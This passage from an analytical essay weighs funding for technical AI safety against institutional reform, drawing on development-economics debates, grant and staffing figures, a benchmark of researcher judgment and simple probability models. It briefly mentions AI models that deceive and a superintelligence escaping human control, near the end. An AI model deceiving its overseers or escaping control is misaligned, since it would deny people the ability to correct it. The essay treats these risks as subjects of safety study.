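Staff numbers suggest a more even balance. One researcher roughly estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in their 2022 estimate. If both estimates are about right, the technical share fell from 75% to 55%, and most of the growth was in non-technical jobs.

That is the best evidence against Casper's claim, but it has two weaknesses. First, non-technical jobs may have little to do with changing rules. A separate count of people working on AI governance in the United States found three researchers for every advocate. Second, counts of dedicated safety organizations leave out much of the technical work done elsewhere. In one collection of academic safety papers from 2026, only 150 of 954 had backing from a dedicated safety organization or funder.

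Equal numbers of people working on technical and institutional approaches wouldn't mean equal spending, because technical researchers need computing power and AI companies compete to hire them. Coefficient Giving says it encourages its strongest grantees to plan larger budgets for computing and salaries.

### How good the rankings can be

All these choices depend on judging work before anyone has done it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well safety researchers agree on such judgments, in order to build a benchmark for AI models. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety experiments and asked ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

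Baig and colleagues found that before discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed with strongly confident colleagues 68% of the time, but agreement across all comparisons was only 49%, so discussion raised agreement only where someone ended up confident. For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers matched those judgments an estimated 77% of the time, and the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%.

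The 77% therefore describes the clearest cases. It also measures agreement about quality. The top score meant that a proposal resembled the work of a full-time safety researcher, and nobody ran the experiments to see which were worth doing. A reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and the schedule did allow 150 minutes of reading and discussion for every 15 proposals. Longer study might produce more agreement. But all the proposals were for experiments, and comparing an experiment with a campaign for a liability law is presumably harder.

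Asking more people can help. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.53,

which makes p about 0.62. A majority of three such judges would be right 68% of the time, and a majority of eleven 80%. Most areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey had too few ratings to gain much in this way. And if the true rate of agreement is 50%, which the data allow, each judge is guessing and a larger panel adds nothing.

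A larger panel also adds little if its members make the same mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which researchers and funders often share offices, friends and partners in a few cities, and argues that they can mistake groupthink for truth. (Transformer's own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) If that is right, a hundred experts who broadly agree may hold far fewer independent opinions.

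Donors could at least write down their criteria for grants. The former head of a group that advocated AI legislation has complained that the main AI safety donors apply no formal criteria to most governance grants. The critic had earlier helped run public competitions for homelessness grants, in which a programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance. Applicants knew the rules in advance and could see afterwards who had won and why. The critic sent a draft of the complaint to the five largest institutional donors. Several people replied with corrections, but the critic thought none of them affected the main point.

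The critic's group had depended on such donors, so this account isn't neutral, but some of the donors' own experience supports it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to give $2 million to $4 million through its Freedom track, one of three in its main 2026 round. Manifund reports that this track ended up with $31 million, more than the other two combined. The head of the organization running the round said its process had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators.

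Coefficient Giving has simplified its grant approval. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and the mathematicians' institute waited 12 days from the first conversation to get its $10 million. The funder argues that AI may transform the world within a few years, so money is worth more to an organization today than in two years. That is a good reason to decide quickly, but a donor can do so and still publish its criteria.

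A points system for AI governance would probably reward meetings with legislators or citations of papers, because officials can't count catastrophes that didn't happen the way they can count apartments. The critic accepts that feedback in this field is poor and would let donors overrule the points if they explained why.

### Explanations for a technical tilt

Slightly more people in the field now work on technical fixes than on institutional change. The funding gap may be much larger, though nobody knows its size. An equal split wouldn't necessarily be right.

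If the field tilts toward technical fixes, its researchers' training may be one reason. Of the 43 participants who told O'Brien and colleagues about their backgrounds, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in policy. Uuk and colleagues' broader group preferred audits and reporting. But the two groups answered different questions about different lists, so their backgrounds may not explain why their preferences differed. The explanation also fits poorly with the staff estimates, in which non-technical work grew fivefold while technical work doubled.

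Taste may do more to explain which technical topics become popular. Transformer cites the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Taste may also favour research over politics. The critic of governance grants counted four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate on the donors' AI safety teams, which would help explain why researchers outnumber advocates even within governance.

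Companies' interests may be a second cause. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. Companies also have a reason to prefer better technical methods to rules that bind them. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Its stated priorities for AI safety are defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people. They don't include rules for developers, as one would expect if companies' interests shape the field's priorities.

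Company influence explains less about Coefficient Giving, the source of most of the money. According to Manifund, the funder by default gives away any shares it acquires in for-profit AI companies, so that its policy grants stay independent of them. Companies might still influence the funder through shared staff and friendships, but the published figures can't show whether they do.

The third explanation is that researchers and donors favour what they can measure. In *More evidence won't save development*, Todd Moss argues that randomized trials shifted attention in development economics from how poor countries grow rich to whatever researchers could easily test. His example is a trial that connected very poor homes in western Kenya to the electricity grid and found little benefit after two or three years. Moss, who works on energy, expects the gains to come from farms and workshops with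 cheap, reliable power. But no business would agree to blackouts for the sake of a trial, so the researchers studied homes. He has heard people cite the result as proof that connections aren't worthwhile.

Moss accepts that trials made aid agencies pay more attention to cost. He overstates when he writes that trials have almost taken over the field, since McKenzie put them at about 10% of its papers. Even at that share, trials can draw talent and prestige away from larger questions.

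Evaluations are prominent at the top of the ranking in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, but this is limited evidence that the AI safety field favours work that is easy to measure, because the survey defined tractability as measurable progress. Tests for deception also scored 4.75 for importance, so experts didn't favour them merely because their results are easy to count. Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in computer and infrastructure security. The researchers attribute these gaps to technical complexity and the need for larger, longer programmes. Uuk and colleagues' participants also strongly supported whistleblower protection, which has no benchmark.

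The evidence from grants is also mixed. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites an analysis in which 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in recorded technical safety grants for 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. A single programme may explain this high share, since O'Brien and colleagues mention $25 million in grants for benchmarks of AI agents. The recorded grants came to only a sixth of the $168 million the funder says it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Its largest AI safety grant so far, the $160 million for Resolution, is for alignment research, some of which may be much harder to score than a benchmark.

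## Comparing what more effort on each route would buy

A donor can't tell from grant totals and staff counts what another $10 million would achieve. Some development economists have tried to estimate this for their own field by comparing research on national economic policy with programmes that did well in trials. Depending on the assumptions, the results range from the two being about equal to policy research being thousands of times better.

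### A small chance of a very large gain

Pritchett treats the value of research as the product of three numbers: the chance that it yields knowledge people can use, the chance that this knowledge changes what happens, and the size of the gain if it does. If the gain is large enough, the research can be worth funding even when both chances are tiny.

Pritchett's main example is India, which came close to an economic crisis in 1991. The government averted it, relied more on markets and opened the economy further to the world, and growth sped up in 1993 and again in 2002. Hundreds of people contributed to the reforms, including researchers at ICRIER, a Delhi think tank that the Ford Foundation had helped to start. Pritchett estimates that Indians earned about $2 trillion more than they would have if growth had continued as before. If the think tank raised the chance of the reforms by just one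 percentage point, the expected value of its work was $20 billion, and the foundation had probably spent only tens of millions.

Pritchett worked through the chances in more detail in an earlier essay, *The Perils of Partial Attribution* (Center for Global Development, 2017). He put the gain higher, at $3.6 trillion, and assumed that the foundation gave $36 million, though he said he had no idea what the real sum was.

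| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Added chance of an effective think tank | 50% | 10% |
| Added chance of reform if there is one | 10% | 1% |
| Both together | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average gain | $180 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Gain per dollar | $5,000 | $100 |

If the foundation had spent the $36 million on girls' schooling, Pritchett thinks it might have gained $7.2 million at best. But it could have named the girls and published their photographs, whereas nobody can prove that a think tank caused a boom. He compares donors who insist on such proof to a basketball player who improves his own statistics but loses the team points by shooting when a teammate has a better chance of scoring.

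India is a favorable example, because Pritchett chose it after the growth had happened. A donor in 1982 couldn't have known which think tank would matter. If the foundation had needed to fund 100 think tanks to find one as useful as ICRIER, it would have spent $3.6 billion, and the pessimistic case would only have broken even. The optimistic case would still have returned $50 per dollar.

In *Growth and the case against randomista development*, Hillebrandt and Halstead (2020) used Pritchett's argument to challenge donors who favour tested charities. ("Randomistas" is a nickname for economists who run randomized trials.) They compared the grant to the Indian think tank with the graduation programme for very poor households, which they estimated produces $1.70 of benefits per dollar. Using Pritchett's optimistic probabilities, they found the grant 2,918 times as cost-effective as the graduation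 programme.

Hillebrandt and Halstead then tried assumptions that favour the tested programmes. They used Pritchett's pessimistic estimate of the think tank's chances of success and replaced India's gain with Vietnam's after 1989, the middle case in his sample of growth episodes. They also compared the think tank with a malaria charity, which they took to be three times as cost-effective as graduation. They found the two about equally effective, to within an order of magnitude. Pritchett values Vietnam's gain at $455 billion, which implies a return of about $13 per dollar for the think tank, against about $5 for the malaria charity.

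The new assumptions cut the think tank's return almost 400-fold. Vietnam's smaller gain accounts for a factor of eight, and the two chances, which nobody has measured, account for a factor of fifty. The calculation is good evidence that a small chance of influencing policy can be enough, but it can't show that any particular grant has even that chance.

It is also weak evidence about marginal value. Hillebrandt and Halstead estimate that employing all the world's economists for fifty years cost about $300 billion. China's faster growth after 1977 was worth $14 trillion, so the whole profession would have outperformed the graduation programme if it had made China's change of policy about 3.4 percentage points more likely. It may well have done so, but donors are deciding whether to fund additional work, and Hillebrandt and Halstead acknowledge that the value of that work depends on what a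 donor could fund now.

### What defenders of tested programmes reply

Banerjee and Duflo argue that economists know very little about how to make a country grow. But child mortality has fallen sharply even in some very poor, slow-growing countries, because governments concentrated on vaccines, newborn care and malaria. Researchers can measure what such efforts achieve and abandon those that fail. Chris Blattman, another economist who runs trials, complains that it is very hard to connect a growth economist's salary with somebody's better life forty years later.

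Pritchett answers that China, India, Vietnam and Indonesia changed their policies partly because of what economists had found, and then grew much faster. Anyone who thinks the advice was worthless has to attribute that growth to luck. He also argues that advice can do as much good as better anti-poverty programmes even if it rarely works. Suppose it gave one very poor country in ten twenty years of faster growth, enough to halve its poverty rate, and did nothing for the other nine. Poverty would still fall by 3.6 percentage points on average, about as much as he expects from better programmes.

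But advice that fails may be worse than no advice. Pritchett accepts that growth recommendations seemed not to work in Latin America's "lost decades" and in some former Soviet countries. Hillebrandt and Halstead say critics can't claim both that economists have no influence and that their influence is dangerous. But a critic can consistently claim that economists influence governments and often can't tell good advice from bad.

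The Indian calculation leaves this possibility out. In the pessimistic case, the grant adds a 0.1% chance of a $3.6 trillion gain. Pritchett estimates that Brazil's slowdown after 1980 cost $7.5 trillion. If the grant also added a 0.05% chance of a loss that large, the expected loss would be $3.75 billion, slightly more than the expected gain of $3.6 billion. So the result depends on how much more often good advice prevails than bad, which is harder to judge than whether advice has any influence.

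Another objection, from a reader of Hillebrandt and Halstead's post, was that obviously terrible economic policies have become rare, and that poor implementation and politicians who don't want reform now hold countries back. Hillebrandt replied that about a fifth of countries still have bad policies. Even so, a country can abandon a disastrous policy only once, so past gains may overstate what advice can achieve now.

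GiveWell replied that growth is hard to evaluate because it has many interacting causes. It planned to begin with narrower rules, such as limits on lead in paint and pesticide regulation. These are institutional changes, but researchers can measure their effects on health.

Kremer has answered the economic argument with a portfolio of his own. He co-founded Development Innovation Ventures, a fund within the US aid agency USAID that paid for small pilots, gave larger grants to test promising ones, and kept its largest for expanding those that worked. In its first two years it supported 41 innovations. Duflo and Kremer (2023) report that nine of them reached more than a million people, and that the researchers could put a money value on five. By 2019 those five had produced $281 million in benefits, 17 times the cost of all 41 projects, including administration, which implies a total cost of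 about $16.5 million.

The five included affordable glasses, dispensers for treating water, and road safety stickers, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*. Kremer and his colleagues counted no benefits from the other 36, so the true return should be higher unless some of those did serious harm. They called their threshold of a million people arbitrary, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, but a lower threshold could only have added benefits. This method avoids the main weakness of the Indian example because it includes the cost of the failures. However, one of the researchers had founded the fund, and the result depends heavily on a few successes.

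A return of $17 per dollar is higher than the about $13 in Hillebrandt and Halstead's unfavourable case for growth, but far below Pritchett's $100 or $5,000. It is the only one of these figures that comes from measured results. In total, though, the five innovations produced less than a tenth of the $3.6 billion in Pritchett's pessimistic case. The return per dollar matters more to a donor with a few million dollars, while the total matters more to someone asking why countries become rich.

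Pritchett guesses that trials have made programme spending 0 to 2% more effective. The upper figure isn't trivial. Hillebrandt and Halstead put global aid at about $180 billion a year. If 80% of that goes to programmes, a 2% improvement is equivalent to an extra $2.9 billion of spending a year. Pritchett would reply that much programme spending achieves little in the first place.

The fund's history also shows how much a tested programme can depend on politics. The Center for Global Development reports that the fund closed when the government dismantled USAID, and that its supporters relaunched it in February 2026 as an independent non-profit. Its good results didn't prevent its closure, although they probably helped it attract private money.

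### Pritchett's test of what matters

In 2006 Pritchett visited a women's self-help group in West Bengal with a World Bank team. One of the women said that because the visitors' countries were so much richer, their self-help groups must be much better, and she asked how they worked. The visitors came from four rich countries, and none knew whether their countries had ever had such groups.

Pritchett tells this story in the Center for Global Development's *Is Your Impact Evaluation Asking Questions That Matter?* (2014), where he proposes a four-part "smell test" for whether something is important for development. If it is, rich countries such as Denmark should have more of it than poor ones such as Mali. Today's rich countries should have at least as much of it as they had in 1870. Countries that have developed quickly since 1950, such as South Korea, should have more of it than countries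 that haven't, such as Haiti. And a country should have more of it when it is growing fast than when it is growing slowly, so China should have had more of it after 1978 than before.

He says nearly all serious explanations of growth pass two or three parts of the test. He asks readers to try it on the 20 kinds of programme in Vivalt's database, and plainly expects most to fail.

The test can wrongly count against a programme. Denmark doesn't use treated bed nets, but only because it has no malaria. A better question would be whether rich countries have less malaria, and they do. The test can also be too lenient, since dishwashers would probably pass all four parts. Pritchett says that passing shows only that something might be important, and doesn't establish which is cause and which is effect. The test also doesn't measure the cost of getting more of something good.

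Applying the test to AI requires a substitute for each comparison, so the answers here are inferences. The technical method is Anthropic's training on examples in which a model reasons about its values. The institutional reform is to use auditors whom the developer neither chooses nor pays, as in the Gujarat trial.

| Pritchett's comparison | Equivalent for AI | Training on reasons | Auditors the developer doesn't choose |
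|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and poor countries | Safer and less safe developers | Cannot be run: no common measure of safety, and training is mostly secret | Cannot be run: no frontier developer has them |
| The same countries now and in 1870 | The same developers now and some years ago | Misleading, because models have also become more dangerous | Cannot be run |
| Countries that developed quickly and slowly | Developers whose safety improved quickly and slowly | Cannot be run: too few developers, and no common measure | Cannot be run |
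| One country in good and bad periods | One developer's models with and without the method | Partly passes: Anthropic's models improved, but it changed other things too | Cannot be run |

The comparison over time is misleading because developers do more safety training than they did a few years ago, but their models can also do more damage. This correlation doesn't show that safety training causes danger, just as the presence of more firefighters at larger fires doesn't show that firefighters cause fires.

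The test provides one piece of weak evidence for the training method. It can't assess the auditors because it relies on past differences and nobody has tried that reform, so the lack of a result doesn't count against them. Researchers could look at industries with stricter outside checks, such as aviation, but engineers there know much better what to measure.

### When the method exists and everyone uses it

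Pritchett's expected-value argument is easier to apply to AI, but there it doesn't automatically favour institutions. In development, policy research has the higher expected value because a national boom is worth vastly more than any single programme. In AI, a training method and a safety law may both aim to prevent the same catastrophe. The stakes are then the same, so the choice depends on how likely each is to succeed and how much it costs.

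Suppose safety requires two things. An adequate technical method must exist, which has probability p, and every relevant developer must use it once it does, which has probability q. The chance of safety is then

p × q.

Suppose the chance that a good method exists, p, is 0.8, and the chance that developers would use it, q, is 0.2. The chance of safety is then 0.16. Raising q by five percentage points increases the chance of safety to 0.20, a gain of 0.04, while raising p by the same amount increases it to 0.17, a gain of 0.01. If the starting values are swapped, so are the gains. Raising either probability by a given amount helps more when the other is higher.

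Casper and Byrnes disagree mostly about p. Casper thinks present methods are nearly good enough, so he sees a high p and a low q. Byrnes thinks inventing a fix and getting it adopted are both very hard, so he sees a low p and a low q.

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, a percentage point on adoption is worth four times as much as a point on the method, so adoption is the better buy unless it costs more than four times as much. Suppose a point costs $10 million on the method and $50 million on adoption. Then $100 million buys ten points on the method, for a gain of 0.02, or two points on adoption, for a gain of 0.016. In this example the money is better spent on technical work, even though adoption is the bigger obstacle. AI agents that do alignment research may already be lowering the cost of technical progress, at least on measurable failures. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what it costs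 to make a safety law more likely.

**Effects of the method on adoption.** A better method may also be cheaper or easier to use. If each point on p brings k points on q, the value of a point on p rises from q to roughly

q + kp.

With the same starting values, technical work becomes as valuable as direct work on adoption when k is 0.75. But k could be negative. Krueger fears that partial progress leads companies to deploy systems they would otherwise have left unused, which would lower q if it made them less likely to take the remaining precautions. At a k of −0.25, a better method would add nothing to safety. Institutional change can also advance technical work, since a law that requires a reliable test for deception gives companies a reason to pay for inventing one.

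If six developers decide independently and each has a 76% chance of using the method, the chance that all six do is about 20%. Guaranteeing that one of them uses it would raise this to 26%. A campaign with a 10% chance of producing a rule that binds all six would raise it to 28%. With twelve such developers, the chance would start at about 4%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent. If they all followed the same leader, the chance could be as high as 76%.

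The product p × q applies only to dangers that a single careless developer could cause. For everyday harms, partial adoption brings much of the benefit.

**Harms that alignment does not prevent.** Aligned systems can still serve malicious people, or leave most of the population without bargaining power. If h is the chance of catastrophe from such causes, the chance of safety becomes

p × q × (1 − h).

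Suppose h is 0.3. If p and q are both 0.9, lowering h by five percentage points adds about 0.041, while raising either p or q by five points adds about 0.032. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, lowering h by five points adds only 0.008, while raising q by five points adds 0.028. Casper's concern about misuse and systemic harm therefore matters most if alignment is otherwise going well. Much of the work that would lower h is institutional, though some is technical, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

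Governments or companies might also agree not to build a dangerous system. This table sets the initial probability of such an agreement at zero, leaves out the other harms, and shows the gain from raising each probability by five percentage points.

| Starting point | Chance of safety | Better method | Wider adoption | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method likely, adoption unlikely (0.8, 0.2) | 0.16 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.042 |
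| Method unlikely, adoption likely (0.2, 0.8) | 0.16 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| Both unlikely (0.2, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.048 |
| Both likely (0.9, 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

Doubting that technical methods will work is therefore not automatically a reason to fund more technical research. If a method is unlikely to work and unlikely to be adopted, raising the chance of restraint by one percentage point is worth almost five times as much as raising either of those chances by one point. But restraint may be much harder to achieve, and people would lose whatever good the system could have done. It may also last only a few years, in which case its value depends on what researchers invent during that time.

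### How AI companies differ from poor countries

The development evidence can guide these guesses only where the two cases are alike, and they differ in several ways. We have to infer which route each difference favours.

AI has no equivalent of the 64 former colonies whose institutions economists compared. This favours technical work, because a donor can learn fairly quickly whether a training method passes its tests and stop paying if it doesn't. Without such comparisons, good rules are harder to identify in advance, though no less valuable. Randomizing smaller rules, such as who carries out each check on a developer, would reduce this disadvantage.

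Poor countries can also copy what already works elsewhere. Vaccines and treated nets existed before charities distributed them, and reformers could visit countries with honest courts. Nobody has yet shown how to control an AI system far more capable than people, so there may be no solution to copy for that danger. This favours technical research, and restraint until the research succeeds. The lack of a proven method matters much less for failures that developers already know how to prevent, such as a chatbot that lets users make nude images of strangers.

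Once a method exists, software makes it cheap to spread. *Is Development Economics a Good Investment?* (2021), the NYU Abu Dhabi Institute's summary of the research on the USAID fund, lists low unit costs and distribution through a large business or government among the factors that predicted which innovations would spread. A training method has both advantages, since a developer that applies it to a model reaches all the model's users at once. By contrast, Kenya's ministry had to hire, pay and supervise a teacher in every school. This favours technical work if developers are willing to use the results. But people can copy an open model without its safeguards just as cheaply, which favours rules about which models a developer may release.

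Institutional change is easier when there are few frontier developers. National development requires millions of officials, teachers and business owners to behave differently, whereas the American government's deadline for hiring safety auditors applied to six companies. One law or agreement could bind all of them, and inspectors would have few places to visit. But these companies can resist a law more effectively than Gujarat's small factories could, and the advantage of having few developers would shrink if dozens more learned to build equally dangerous systems.

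If the danger is close, technical work probably has the advantage because it can take effect sooner. A developer can put a new training method into its next model within months. By contrast, ICRIER opened about ten years before India's reforms and twelve years before growth sped up, and the growth episodes in Pritchett's data typically lasted from ten to thirty years. Laws can take effect faster than economies change, but more slowly than a new training method, as the 18-month delay in the draft SAFE AI Act shows. If the danger lasts for decades, speed matters less, and a method designed for one generation of models may not work on later ones.

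The possibility of an irreversible failure changes the economists' reasoning most. Kremer's fund could accept that most of its projects would never reach a million people, because each failure cost little. A country can try another economic policy even after a disastrous one. If Shapira is right that people won't get a second chance after a superintelligence escapes control, a few great successes can't make up for one such failure. This favours institutions that can block a release. Many failures in laboratory research are still acceptable, as long as no developer releases a dangerous system relying on an unproven method.
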